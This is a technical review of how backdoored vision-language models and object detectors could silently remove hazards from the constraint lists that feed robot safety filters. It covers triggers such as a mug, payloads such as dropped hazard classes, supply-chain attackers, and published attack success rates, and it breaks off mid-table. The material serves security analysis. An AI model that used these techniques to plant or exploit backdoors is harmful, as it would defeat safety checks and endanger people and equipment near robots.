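# Backdoored vision-language models as a source of robot safety constraints

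## How a vision-language model sets a robot's safety limits, and what a backdoor in it is

A safety filter is a controller that sits between a robot's motors and the source of its commands (a human operator, a planner or a learned policy). It changes commanded motions only as much as needed to keep the robot within set limits. Engineers have usually written those limits by hand as geometric rules, such as keeping clear of the table or keeping the arm from hitting itself. Some recent filters take part of their limits from a vision-language model (VLM), which takes in images and text and outputs text, labels, boxes or masks. The VLM identifies the hazards in a scene, and the filter keeps the robot away from them. The robot can then follow semantic constraints, which are limits that depend on what an object is, such as keeping water out of the space above a laptop.

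The integrator, the firm that assembles a robot, its software and its safety functions into a working installation, may well download such a model instead of training one. A model from a third party can carry a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. If the trigger is a particular mug, the model can pass every test that doesn't include the mug, then leave a hazard off the list when the mug is on the table. The filter cannot correct the omission because it works only from the list it receives.

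### From depth images to a list of hazards

In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built what they believe to be the first system to combine this kind of scene understanding with a controller that has formal safety guarantees. It runs on a seven-joint Franka arm, which either a person or a learned policy steers. In one example, the arm holds a cup of water and a laptop lies on the table.

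The system starts with 50 to 200 images of the scene, each of which records a colour and a distance for every pixel. Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects without naming them, divides each image into masks. The software then projects the pixels under each mask into 3D space, which produces a cloud of points for each object. None of these clouds, including the laptop's, has a label yet.

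The system names each object using CLIP, a model that turns pictures and short texts into lists of numbers called embeddings, with matching pictures and texts placed close together. It computes an embedding for every mask and uses it, along with the geometry, to work out which masks in different images show the same object. It then compares each object's embedding with those of the category names in ScanNet200, a dataset of indoor scenes, and assigns the name with the highest cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings). The procedure that Brunke and colleagues describe accepts the best match however poor it is, so a wrong name reaches the next step with nothing to distinguish it from a right one.

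In the next step, a large language model (GPT-4o in the experiments) receives a short text description of the scene, the name of the object in the gripper and the name of one object in the scene. The user writes the description, or a VLM infers it from a few images. The language model then judges whether any of twelve spatial relations, such as above, under or around, is unsafe for this pair of objects, whether the arm should show extra caution near the scene object, and whether the gripper may rotate freely. For the cup and the laptop, the answers are (laptop, above), (laptop, caution) and constrained rotation. The whole process, from scene to list of constraints, is called constraint extraction.

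Brunke and colleagues tested this last step on a set of more than 50 constraints with known answers. When they asked for the full list in one prompt, the model found 78% of the true constraints, and only 29% of those it listed were true. When they used a separate prompt for each question, it found 99%, and 60% of those it listed were true. Finding the true constraints matters more for safety, because a missing constraint may lead the robot to ruin a laptop, while an unnecessary one makes it take a detour. The team adjusted the prompt until they were satisfied with the accuracy. On the robot, they asked each question about a spatial relation several times and took the majority answer.

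### From the list to a corrected command

"Above the laptop" has to become a volume. The software copies the laptop's points, lifts the copy beyond the arm's reach, and fits a smooth closed surface, a superquadric, around the original and the copy together. The result is a column that stands on the laptop. A function g describes it: g equals 1 on the surface, less than 1 inside and more than 1 outside. With x for the position of the gripper, the system defines

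h(x) = g(x) − 1

and the safe set, the set of robot states that the constraints allow, contains every position where h(x) ≥ 0. With several constraints there are several functions h, and all of them must be non-negative.

The rule that keeps the robot in this set comes from control theory. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set it out as a limit on how fast h may fall:

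dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is any strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the boundary, h is large and the robot may approach quickly. At the boundary, h and the right-hand side are both zero, so h may not fall any further. A function h is a control barrier function (CBF) if, at every state, at least one available command satisfies the inequality. Ames and colleagues prove that a robot that starts inside the safe set never leaves it if its controller always satisfies the inequality and its commands vary smoothly enough with the state. If noise or a modelling error pushes the robot out, the same rule drives it back. However, they define safety only with respect to a given set, and the theorem does not show that the set is the right one.

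The filter applies the rule by solving a small optimisation problem, a quadratic program, 45 times a second:

minimise ‖u − u_cmd‖² + w · R(u)

subject to dh_i/dt ≥ −α_i(h_i) for every constraint i

The vector u holds the seven joint velocities, and u_cmd holds the velocities that the operator or policy requested. R(u) is a penalty on turning the gripper, with weight w. Besides the semantic constraints, the program includes constraints that prevent the robot from colliding with its surroundings, colliding with itself or moving its joints past their limits.

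As an invented example, suppose the column above the laptop extends 20 cm from its centre line, and the cup is 30 cm from that line and moving straight inward at 30 cm per second. For the simplest surface, g is the square of (distance ÷ 20 cm), so g = 2.25 and h = 1.25. With α(h) = h², h may fall by at most about 1.56 per second, so the filter cuts the commanded inward speed from 30 to roughly 10 cm per second. The speed limit is about 4 mm per second two centimetres from the surface, and zero at the surface.

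The answer "caution" makes α smaller. In one demonstration, Brunke and colleagues compared h² with ¼h², which in the example would cut each speed ceiling to a quarter of its value. The rotation answer sets the weight w, and "free rotation" makes it zero. Only the unsafe relation moves the boundary of the semantic safe set, so if (laptop, above) is absent from the list, the program has no inequality for the column above the laptop. The team recorded no violations with the filter on, but it counted violations against the constraints that its own models had generated.

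### Where the output of a third-party model enters

| Step | Model | Output | What a wrong output changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining objects | Segment Anything | Masks | Which 3D points count as the laptop, or whether it exists as an object |
| Naming objects | CLIP | Embeddings, hence labels | The name that the language model receives, and the matching of views |
| Describing the scene (optional) | A VLM | Text | The context in every prompt |
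| Listing hazards | GPT-4o | Relations, caution, rotation | Which inequalities exist, the functions α, the weight w |
| Splitting an object into parts (optional) | A segmentation model | Parts such as screen and keyboard | The shape of the forbidden volume |

Anyone can download Segment Anything and CLIP, but GPT-4o runs on OpenAI's own servers, and an integrator can only send it queries. A firm that wants to compute the hazard list on the robot, or at a site without a reliable connection, would have to use an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

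Other designs use a VLM more directly. In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) added a filter called AEGIS to a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns images and instructions directly into robot actions. Their VLM, GLM-4.5V, receives one camera image and the task instruction and must name the single most critical obstacle. Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector (a model that finds objects named in free text), draws boxes for that name, and the software keeps only the box with the highest confidence. It converts the depth points inside that box into an ellipsoid, and the ellipsoid into one CBF constraint. The constraint therefore depends on one name and one box. Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will not hit the obstacle, but the first assumption of their theorem is an "accurate safety assessment". They attribute the collisions that still occurred in simulation mainly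 to errors in the stages before the controller, including misidentified obstacles.

*From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) describes a method for mobile robots that starts from a spoken or written instruction such as "do not go beneath tables". A language model turns the instruction into a record with a constraint type, an object, a buffer distance and speed limits. Two segmentation models then mark the object in the camera image. One is based on CLIP and accepts arbitrary object names but draws rough outlines, while the other draws good outlines but doesn't name the objects. The software keeps only the well-drawn regions that overlap enough with the CLIP mask. If the CLIP mask is empty, no region is kept and the software treats the floor under the table as free. A filter then simulates possible trajectories instead of using a control barrier function (CBF), and Feng and colleagues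 state that it does not formally guarantee lasting safety.

A VLM can also define the unsafe set directly, without the chain of masks and shapes, if it serves as the failure function, which decides which states count as failures. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) includes an evaluation of eleven VLMs in this role for robot manipulation.

### Backdoor, trigger and payload

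Backdoors in neural networks are older than any of these filters. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a user who pays an outside party to train a network or downloads one from a public repository. They built a classifier for US street signs that read a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it had a particular sticker on it. The sticker is the trigger, which is the object, pattern, word or condition that sets off the backdoor. The wrong reading is the payload, which is what the model does once triggered. On signs without a trigger, the classifier's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

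Gu and colleagues formally state two conditions for a successful backdoor. Without the trigger, the model must do well enough on the user's own validation data for the user to accept it. With the trigger, it must give an output that the attacker wants and that an honestly trained model would not give. *CBV* (2026), a study of attacks through training data, applies both conditions to VLMs, requiring normal behaviour on clean inputs and the attacker's chosen output on triggered ones.

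Each condition has its measure, and Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, give the usual definitions:

clean accuracy = share of correct answers on inputs without the trigger

attack success rate = share of triggered inputs on which the payload occurs

For detectors and segmentation models, the attack success rate counts missed objects or wrong masks. It is measured on different inputs from clean accuracy, so high clean accuracy does not indicate whether the attack success rate is low. Brunke and colleagues tuned their prompt on a benchmark of 50-odd constraints, which tests clean accuracy. Their majority vote removes random errors but would not help much against a backdoor, because a triggered model can return the same wrong answer every time.

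An attacker makes an adversarial image by computing a change to the input that causes a model trained without tampering to fail. An attacker who plants a backdoor alters the model beforehand and can therefore freely choose the trigger, such as an ordinary sticker.

Besides stickers, Abbasi and colleagues describe triggers that are faint patterns spread over the whole image, geometric distortions, and "semantic" triggers, which are natural things such as a pair of glasses. Everyday objects suit a robot's surroundings best, because nobody would find one unusual in a kitchen or a workshop. A visual trigger can only affect a model that receives images, which in Brunke and colleagues' system means the segmentation models, CLIP and the optional VLM. The language model receives text, so its trigger would have to be a word or phrase, perhaps the name of an object that another model has correctly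 recognised.

Two payloads matter most for a robot that relies on constraint extraction. The first is a dropped hazard class, in which the model stops reporting one kind of object as a hazard while the trigger is in view. The model may give the laptop no mask, label it as something that water cannot harm, or label it correctly but omit the relation "above" from the list. In AEGIS, the VLM would name a harmless box as the most critical obstacle instead of the glass in the arm's path.

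The other payload relabels a region as safe. The object can stay on the list, but the model marks part of the scene that the constraint should cover as free. Feng and colleagues' robot would still have the instruction about tables, but its mask would leave out the table in front of it. A VLM used as the failure function would classify a dangerous state as acceptable. A backdoor could also turn "caution" into "no caution". This change is milder because the robot would approach the boundary faster but not cross it.

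### Who could plant a backdoor

Many hands touch a model before it reaches a robot, and they differ in what they control.

- The publisher of the model controls everything in it. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) describes a malicious provider who tampers with a VLM's architecture, the executable logic that comes with the weights, and who needs no access to the user's data, prompts or infrastructure. An integrator who retrains the model on clean data does not necessarily remove the implant. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) treats this as a threat of its own for AI agents, and Gu and colleagues measured it early on: after they retrained their US sign classifier on Swedish signs, it still performed 25% worse on average when the trigger was present.

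- A fine-tuner adapts somebody else's model to a task, for instance to the stock of one warehouse. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of security in robots that run on foundation models, note that the backdoor attacks they surveyed typically need control over the training pipeline, and they count this as a practical limit. A contractor hired for the adaptation has that control as part of the job.

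- An adapter author publishes a small file of extra weights that users merge with a well-known base model. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) assumes an author who chooses the training data and the procedure, writes the description on the public hub, and can try the adapter on any inputs before release. The base model may be entirely honest.

- A data contributor has the least control. The attacker in *CBV* publishes a dataset and knows nothing about the model that somebody will train on it, so there is no chance to check whether the backdoor took hold. Very little data may be enough all the same. Slides by Vassilev, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, put the share of poisoned data that can induce failures in generative models at about 0.001%, though a figure on a slide is weak support for any particular VLM.

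- The supplier of a whole module delivers the camera software, the models and the interface as one product, and the integrator may not know which models are inside. Tampering can also sit outside the weights. Gong and colleagues class a trojanised package for ROS 2, a widely used robot software framework, as a compromise of the software supply chain and not of the model. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) adds a redistributor who takes an honest model, changes only the template that formats its prompts, and uploads the package again with its weights intact.

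## What a safety filter does when a constraint is missing

Suppose one of these parties succeeds, and a model now drops the relation (laptop, above) whenever a certain mug is on the table. The filter's code and mathematics are unchanged, and we can work out much of what it does next from the definition of the safe set, without an experiment.

### A guarantee about the set that the filter receives

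Let C_i be the set of positions where h_i(x) ≥ 0. With n constraints, the safe set is the overlap of all of them:

C = C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ

If constraint k is missing, the filter uses C′, the overlap of the remaining constraint sets. C′ contains all of C, plus positions that C_k would have excluded, in this case the column above the laptop. The theorem of Ames and colleagues holds for C′ as it did for C, but a robot can stay inside C′ while holding a cup of water right above the keyboard.

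A safety filter raises no alarm when a constraint is missing. Each inequality rules out some joint velocities, so removing one cannot shrink the set of permitted commands. If the optimization problem had a solution, it still has one, because any command that satisfied all n inequalities also satisfies the remaining n − 1. The minimum objective value can only fall or stay the same, so the filter interferes no more than before. The smallest of the remaining h values can only rise or stay the same. An engineer checking whether the filter works would probably log these quantities, and at any given arm position they would look the same as before or better. A warning has to come from outside the filter, such as from a comparison with a second model or from a person who notices the cup.

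The motion itself may not look wrong. The system that Brunke and colleagues built rightly lets the arm carry a dry sponge over electronic devices. An observer who doesn't know what the gripper holds can't tell this motion from a dangerous one.

The remaining protection depends on which model failed. Brunke and colleagues fit a separate collision constraint to each object's point cloud, regardless of the object's label. If the language model omits the relation, or CLIP mislabels the laptop, the arm still can't strike the laptop, though it can carry water over it. If the segmentation model produces no mask for the laptop, there is no point cloud, so both the collision and semantic constraints disappear.

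### A constraint that is present but wrongly set

A payload that lowers the level of caution changes only α. With ¼h² for caution and h² otherwise, the limit on how fast h may fall rises at h = 0.5 from 0.0625 to 0.25 per second. For the invented column with a radius of 20 cm, h = 0.5 lies about 4.5 cm outside the surface, and the speed ceiling there goes from 0.5 to 2 cm per second. If the arm always moves at its ceiling, then

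1/h(t) = 1/h(0) + ct

where c is ¼ with caution and 1 without. Bringing h from 0.5 down to 0.1 takes 32 seconds in the first case and 8 in the second. In neither case does h reach zero.

Brunke and colleagues compared the two functions on the real arm as it carried a cup of water near some books, overriding the caution level by hand. The arm approached the boundary faster without caution. In their program, the caution answer also sets α for the collision constraints, so a wrong answer lets the arm approach the laptop itself faster too.

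That h never reaches zero depends on the assumption that the controller can command joint velocities directly. A real arm has inertia, and a study of humanoid robots shows what a wrong setting can cost once inertia matters. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not an Accident*, examined seven filters, some of them based on control barrier functions. The setting that concerned them is the escape rate, the rate at which a filter forces the robot to recover once it has come too close to an obstacle. For a robot whose commands set accelerations, the requirement has the form

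d′ + k·d″ ≥ D

where d is the clearance, d′ and d″ are its first and second rates of change, k is a fixed weight and D is the escape rate. The inequality can hold while d′ is negative, which means that the gap is still closing. As an invented example, let the filter step in when an arm is 5 cm from an obstacle and closing at 50 cm per second, with k = 0.2 seconds. If D is 10 cm per second and the filter does no more than it must, the arm needs 6.4 cm to stop, and it hits the obstacle. With D at 40 cm per second it stops after 3.5 cm.

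If the escape rate is too high, the joints may be unable to produce the recovery that the inequality requires, and the program then has no solution. When Bao and colleagues raised the rate step by step in one simulated case, the collision went away at first, but beyond a certain value the task failed again. They found failures for all seven filters in simulation and reproduced one scenario per filter on a Unitree G1 humanoid. In these runs, the program included the obstacle at the correct position, and no model was backdoored. However, the scenarios came from a search for failures, and Bao and colleagues say they cannot estimate how common such failures are.

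For the caution payload, the study gives reason to doubt that a larger α is harmless, even though the theorem still holds. An arm moving at 2 cm per second has little momentum, so the danger close to the boundary is probably small. The danger grows farther out, where h² permits much higher speeds.

The rotation answer carries no guarantee, even without an attack, because it only sets the weight of a penalty. In the scene with books, the gripper's median turning speed was 75% lower for a cup of water, with the penalty active, than for a dry sponge, with the penalty inactive. A backdoor payload that changes "constrained rotation" to "free rotation" removes the penalty, and the arm can then tip the cup over while every h stays non-negative.

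### Measurements with the semantic limits removed

Brunke and colleagues compared three set-ups: no filter, a filter with geometric limits only, and the full semantic filter. A person steered the arm through five trajectories for each of eight combinations of scene and held object, giving 40 trajectories per set-up. The figures are the average share of time steps that violated any constraint.

| Objects in the scene | In the gripper | No filter | Geometric limits only | Semantic filter |
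|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Dry sponge | 11.06% | 0% | 0% |
| Books | Cup of water | 70.37% | 64.98% | 0% |
| Laptop, books | Nothing | 36.29% | 0% | 0% |
| Laptop, books | Lit candle | 65.21% | 51.33% | 0% |
| Laptop, books | Cup of water | 59.40% | 41.90% | 0% |
| Balloons, paper towel | Cup of water | 28.07% | 0% | 0% |
| Balloons, paper towel | Lit candle | 50.33% | 49.89% | 0% |
| Balloons, paper towel | Knife | 49.07% | 30.85% | 0% |

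The middle set-up represents a robot that has lost all its semantic limits at once. The geometric filter still prevents collisions, since violations drop to zero when the gripper holds a sponge or is empty. With a candle near balloons, however, the filter lowers the violation rate by less than half a percentage point. Avoiding collisions is therefore a poor substitute for knowing what an object is. Water near the balloons produced no violations even without semantic limits, which is consistent with a scene where water could do little damage.

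A backdoor that drops one hazard class would remove only some of these limits, a case the table doesn't include. With water, a candle or a knife in the gripper and no filter, the arm was in violation between 28% and 70% of the time, which suggests that the operators were steering into forbidden regions to test the filter rather than doing ordinary work. The results also vary a lot, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across five runs for water near the books.

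In a small user study by the same team, which was closer to normal use, people moved bottles by remote control to collect training data. Without a filter, they violated a constraint 5% of the time and completed 120 transports an hour. With the filter, they violated none and completed 132. If 5% is typical of purposeful work, a missing limit would matter during a small part of the working day, and a short trial run could easily miss it.

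The navigation experiments of Feng and colleagues show the effect of a single missing limit more clearly, because most of their simulated trials involve just one spoken rule. One baseline, which keeps the collision map but ignores the rule, kept away from no-go zones in 25% of trials, compared with 100% for the full system. For rules about slowing down near something, the figures were 17% and 93%, and for rules about keeping a certain distance, 0% and 100%. The baseline did much better on rules against passing beneath an object, respecting them in 80% of trials, presumably because the shortest path often led elsewhere. How much a missing constraint matters thus depends on whether the robot's task would have taken it towards the hazard anyway. The percentages are rough because each rule had only five trials.

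Feng and colleagues also sent a small wheeled robot through a cluttered office with the rule that it must not go under a standing desk. The baseline took a short cut under the desk and reached its goal without hitting any obstacles, so the run was a success by the measures a customer would look at first. It is easier to notice when a system marks too much of the scene as forbidden. A second baseline tended to do this, and it ran out of time in 45% of the trials with no-go zones.

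*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* reports tests of a filter for a robot arm. The filter is a trained network that receives camera images and a text such as "avoid the milk box". Each test scene held two objects, only one of which was named in the text, and a controller drove the arm towards each of them in separate runs. In a grasping task, the arm touched the named object 26% of the time and the unnamed one 74% of the time. In a wiping task, the rates were 38% and 56%. The filter offers no guarantee and often fails even with the right text, but these differences give an idea of how much a missing name raises the risk of contact.

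### Why asking the same model again does not help

In Brunke and colleagues' benchmark, which used inputs without a trigger, separate prompts found 99% of the true constraints, and 60% of the listed constraints were true. Since about four in ten listed constraints are superfluous even when the model works normally, an omission is harder to spot, and an engineer who sees one fewer constraint than the day before could well mistake it for an improvement.

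The majority vote over repeated queries relies on errors being independent. If each of five answers independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. But if a trigger is present and the payload occurs in 95% of answers, the majority is wrong 99.9% of the time. Voting reduces errors that occur in fewer than half of the answers but amplifies more frequent ones, so it makes a reliable backdoor slightly more effective.

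A vote among the language model's answers also cannot correct an error from an earlier step. If CLIP has labelled the laptop a box, every query will be about a box, and even an uncompromised language model will consistently answer that water may pass above it.

The 99% applies to text questions about objects that already have names. Judging danger from images is much harder for current models. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* tested eleven VLMs on 500 observations from simulated manipulation, half of which showed a violation of a stated rule. The model with the best overall accuracy, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, caught 56.4% of the violations, and GPT-5.5 caught 52.8%. Four of the open-weight models caught fewer than 2% because they called nearly everything safe. None of these models had a known backdoor. If an integrator used one of them to define the unsafe set, missed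 hazards would be too common to suggest tampering.

### What survives an implant in other designs

AEGIS, the filter by Hu and colleagues, has no separate collision map to fall back on if the VLM names the wrong obstacle, so it loses protection that Brunke and colleagues' arm would keep. Over 1,600 simulated episodes, the underlying policy without the filter avoided collisions in only 18.7% of cases when it controlled the gripper's position, and in 17.1% when it also controlled its rotation. AEGIS raised these figures to 77.9% and 68.9%. If a trigger made the VLM name a harmless object, the results would presumably fall back towards the unfiltered ones, at least in scenes like these, where the team had deliberately placed obstacles in the way. The untampered system still collides in 22% to 31% of episodes, so a collision caused by an implant would not stand out.

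A filter can also enforce a constraint correctly but in the wrong place. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a simplified version of AEGIS that receives the obstacle's exact position at the start of an episode and never updates it. With stationary obstacles, between 4% and 36% of episodes ended in a collision, depending on the tasks, compared with 64.5% to 95% without a filter. They then let the obstacle move for a second and a half, while the filter kept enforcing the constraint around its original position. In three of the four groups of tasks, the collision rates were 50%, 90.5% and 80.5% with the filter, and 48.5%, 90% and 82% without it. In the fourth group, the filter still reduced the collision rate from 84.5% to 62%.

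Such designs consult a VLM only once because, according to Park and colleagues, it is too slow to run inside the control loop. Brunke and colleagues likewise build their map and list of constraints before the arm moves. This helps an attacker, because the trigger has to be in view only during that first look, and removing the mug afterwards does not restore the missing limit.

Park and colleagues propose the opposite default, in which the filter treats every movable object as an obstacle except the one the robot is reaching for. A segmentation model outlines these objects at the start and tracks them 20 times a second. To identify the target object, the software reads one attention head of the vision-language-action model (a part of the network whose weights show which image regions it draws on). If the reading is unclear, the filter exempts no object. With moving obstacles, collisions occurred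 in 14% to 34% of episodes.

This filter keeps a hazard on its list even if nothing names it, which blocks the simplest form of the payload. An implant in the segmentation model could still remove an object from the scene altogether. A backdoored policy could also get around the filter, because the filter's only exemption depends on the policy it is meant to restrain. If the policy reached for a glass, its attention would probably be on the glass, so the filter would exempt it. This is inferred from the design, since Park and colleagues did not test a tampered policy. Their filter also handles only collisions, so it cannot express a rule that water must stay away from the space above a laptop.

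The robot of Feng and colleagues keeps more of its protection. It builds its collision map from a laser scanner, without a VLM, and its safety score is the smaller of two margins:

l(x) = min(l_sem(x), l_base(x))

If an implant erases the semantic margin l_sem, the collision margin l_base stays intact. But the route planner uses the same semantic map as the filter, so it will plan a path straight through the forbidden area, and the filter will let the robot follow it.

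This design also lets a person check the language model's record against the instruction. In 60 attempts, the model produced a correct record 52 times and asked for clarification in the other eight. An integrator could add an alarm for any instruction whose object never appears in the camera image, although an instruction about a table would then set off the alarm in every room without one. Brunke and colleagues' system has no instruction to check the output against, because nobody has told the robot which hazards to expect.

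## Laboratory attacks that make detectors and vision-language models drop or rename objects

The argument so far depends on the assumption that someone can build a model that works normally but fails to report a laptop when a trigger appears. Researchers have tested this in experiments on several kinds of model that a constraint extractor may contain.

### Three effects on a detector

Raj and Arora (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning*, credit a 2022 study by Chan and colleagues with extending backdoors from image classifiers to object detectors. The effects defined in that study have become standard. In a disappearance attack, the detector draws no box around an object that is present. In a misclassification attack, it draws the box but gives the wrong name, either to objects that carry the trigger or to every object in the image.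 In a generation attack, it draws a box where there is no object.

A disappearance attack can hide a hazard from the safety filter. If AEGIS gets no bounding box for the glass in the arm's path, the filter has no constraint for the glass. Misclassification can make an unsafe region count as safe, such as the space directly above a laptop when the robot is carrying a cup of water and the laptop is labelled "box".

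Adding a false object seems harmless compared with dropping or renaming a real one, because an extra constraint usually only makes the robot take a detour. AEGIS is an exception because it keeps only the box with the highest confidence. A high-confidence box around an empty patch of table could replace the correct one, and the constraint would then apply to the empty patch instead of the real object.

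### Detectors that find hazards by name

Raj and Arora's attack, TrAP, is the most relevant to the robots described above because its main target is Grounding DINO, the open-vocabulary detector that AEGIS uses to locate its obstacle. They also attacked GLIP, another open-vocabulary detector.

The attack scenario is an ordinary business arrangement in which a customer with a few hundred labelled pictures hires a firm to adapt the detector to them. The firm leaves all the original weights unchanged and adds about 200,000 learned numbers to the parts of the network that process images and text. These numbers are called prompts, though they are not words that anyone types. A check that the base model matches the public original would therefore find nothing wrong.

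The trigger is a small computed pattern. The test software pasted it digitally onto the middle of an object, at a tenth of the width and height of the object's box, so it covered about 1% of the box. Raj and Arora measured the effect with average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when the detector misses objects, invents them or places boxes badly. In the disappearance tests on Grounding DINO, they tried to hide one class in each of six small datasets:

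| Dataset (hidden class) | Test images | Original model, no trigger | Backdoored model, no trigger | Backdoored model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles (bus) | 250 | 78.5 | 83.5 | 6.8 |
| Aquarium (jellyfish) | 127 | 27.5 | 51.4 | 3.6 |
| Aerial drone (car) | 15 | 25.1 | 39.8 | 35.2 |
| Shellfish (lobster) | 116 | 36.1 | 58.4 | 6.9 |
| Thermal camera (person) | 41 | 42.7 | 63.9 | 24.6 |
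| Mushrooms (one of two kinds) | 5 | 51.0 | 80.4 | 26.3 |

The attack success rate was 100% on five of the datasets and 90% on the aerial one, but Raj and Arora warn against relying on that figure. A cruder attack, which added prompts only on the text side, also scored 100% on the vehicle pictures, even though the average precision for buses was 78.6 both with and without the trigger. The success rate counts an object as gone if no box around it has a confidence above 0.5. A detector that gives low confidence to every bus, triggered or not, can therefore score 100% without a working backdoor. Raj and Arora accept an attack as successful only if the trigger at least halves the average precision and the clean score is higher than the original model's. TrAP met this standard on every dataset except the aerial one, though the mushroom result is weak evidence because it is based on only five images.

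In the misclassification tests, the software put the patch on every object outside one chosen class, and the detector labeled between 75% and 100% of these objects as that class. For example, it labeled a motorcycle as a bus. Without the trigger, the backdoored model's mean score over all classes was higher than the original model's on every dataset, rising from 61.5 to 64.9 for vehicles and from 28.3 to 48.0 for the aquarium, so a customer would still get the improvement they paid for. A version that Raj and Arora adapted without a backdoor, using text prompts alone, reached 66.8 on the vehicles, but a customer would have to pay for the same job twice to notice this two-point gap.

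On GLIP, the trigger reduced the average precision of the hidden class to zero on four datasets and to 3.0 on the thermal images. The aerial dataset was again a problem for the attacker because the clean score for cars fell from 24.8 to 4.5, and any customer who tested the model would have rejected it. Raj and Arora report two slightly different sets of misclassification figures for GLIP, but every success rate in both sets is above 75%.

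The backdoor also depended on the exact wording of the customer's request. The misclassification attack on the vehicles succeeded 79% of the time when the text listed "bus", 71% for "buses", 49% for "omnibus" and only 4% for "a bus". An integrator might therefore weaken the attack simply by rewording the request, but Raj and Arora expect that a more careful attacker could remove this dependence on wording. They tested rewording on only one dataset.

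For a robot, the position of the patch matters as much as these percentages. The patch was on the object that the model was meant to drop or rename, so somebody would have to put a sticker on the laptop itself. It is harder to build a trigger from a separate object, such as a mug at the other end of the table.

### A mug anywhere in the picture

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) studied this harder case in *DETOUR*. They attacked DETR, a detector with a fixed list of categories, which they trained and tested on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 kinds of labelled object.

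They first showed why many earlier attacks would be unreliable outside the laboratory. One disappearance attack succeeded 99.6% of the time when the patch was in the top left corner, where it had been during training. When they moved the patch across the image in steps of 50 pixels, the attack's success rate averaged 9.7% across all positions. Such a backdoor would be of little use to an attacker who cannot control where the trigger appears in the camera's view.

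Their own trigger was a real mug, which they photographed from several sides. They pasted these pictures into the test photographs at 50 by 50 pixels, about 0.6% of the image area. The next table compares success with the mug in the corner with the average over all positions, where the software picked a random view of the mug each time. The clean score is mean average precision, counting a box as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half. An untampered DETR scored 72.2.

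| Effect | Mug in the corner | Average over positions | Clean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every object takes one chosen name | 84.7% | 82.6% | 70.2 |
| Disappearance, first variant | 97.7% | 90.6% | 71.1 |
| Disappearance, second variant | 99.8% | 99.4% | 71.7 |
| False objects, first variant | 100% | 99.6% | 72.2 |
| False objects, second variant | 99.7% | 96.9% | 64.4 |

The chosen name in the first row was "person", but Liu and colleagues got similar results with "bottle" (87% in both positions) and "motorbike" (86%). For a robot carrying water, mistaking a laptop for a bottle is much more dangerous than mistaking it for a person, because a robot that took everything on the table for a person would presumably stop. The attack affected the whole scene, whereas TrAP affected only the objects under the patches.

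Liu and colleagues assume a malicious publisher with complete control over the model and its training. They altered 30% of the training images for the misclassification attacks and 70% for the disappearance attacks, far more than an outsider who contributes a few files to a dataset could manage. The mug is a physical object, but the tests used digital images of it, without the glare, motion blur and partly covering hands that a workshop camera would capture. Cups are one of COCO's 80 categories, yet the clean score hardly fell in most variants, so ordinary cups probably don't set off the backdoor very often.

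### Vision-language models that point at the wrong thing

Some VLMs can perform visual grounding, which means they take a picture and a phrase such as "the boy on the left" and return the coordinates of a box around what the phrase describes. An integrator could use such a VLM in place of a separate detector.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *IAG*, altered the weights of three such models so that a trigger redirects the box to whatever object the attacker has chosen in that particular picture. The trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image, which a second network computes afresh from the picture and a description of the chosen object. An answer counted as a success if its box overlapped the chosen object's box by more than half. On RefCOCO, a standard set of photographs with phrases, the results were:

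| Model | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy, backdoored | Clean accuracy, untampered |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 58.9% | 80.7% | 82.1% |
| InternVL-2.5-8B | 66.9% | 89.5% | 90.3% |
| Ferret-7B | 48.9% | 85.3% | 87.5% |

The attack's success rate ranged from 35% to 68% across four sets of photographs. Li and colleagues attribute the failures to the variety of objects that the attacker may point to, many of which never appeared in training. The attack depended on the altered weights. When they changed only the images, at most 5.4% of the answers on RefCOCO matched the attacker's target. Retraining InternVL on clean data lowered the success rate only from 66.9% to 63.6%.

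In a design with a single constraint, such as AEGIS, a box around the wrong object leaves no constraint around the real hazard, even though this attack doesn't make any object disappear.

The trigger is much less practical than a physical object such as a mug. Li and colleagues show examples with phone photographs, but the trigger is a change to an image's pixels that depends on the image's content. Using it on a robot therefore requires access to the pictures on their way from the camera to the model. Someone with that access could cause harm more simply, for instance by replacing the picture.

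### Words work better than pictures

A data contributor has less power than the attackers above. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of twelve attack methods, is the best evidence of what such a person could do to a VLM. Its main tests tamper with about 1% of the fine-tuning data for LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Two of its five attack goals are relevant to constraint extraction. In concept substitution, the model consistently names one thing as another. In perceptual hijack, it answers as if it were looking at a completely different picture. All the triggers were digital, and the success rates below are for four simple ones.

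| Trigger | Concept substitution, LLaVA | Concept substitution, Qwen | Perceptual hijack, LLaVA | Perceptual hijack, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch in the image | 17.1% | 19.9% | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| Picture blended over the whole image | 70.2% | 36.3% | 93.8% | 72.2% |
| Inserted text | 73.0% | 77.5% | 98.4% | 99.0% |
| Patch and text together | 77.5% | 38.8% | 98.7% | 98.5% |

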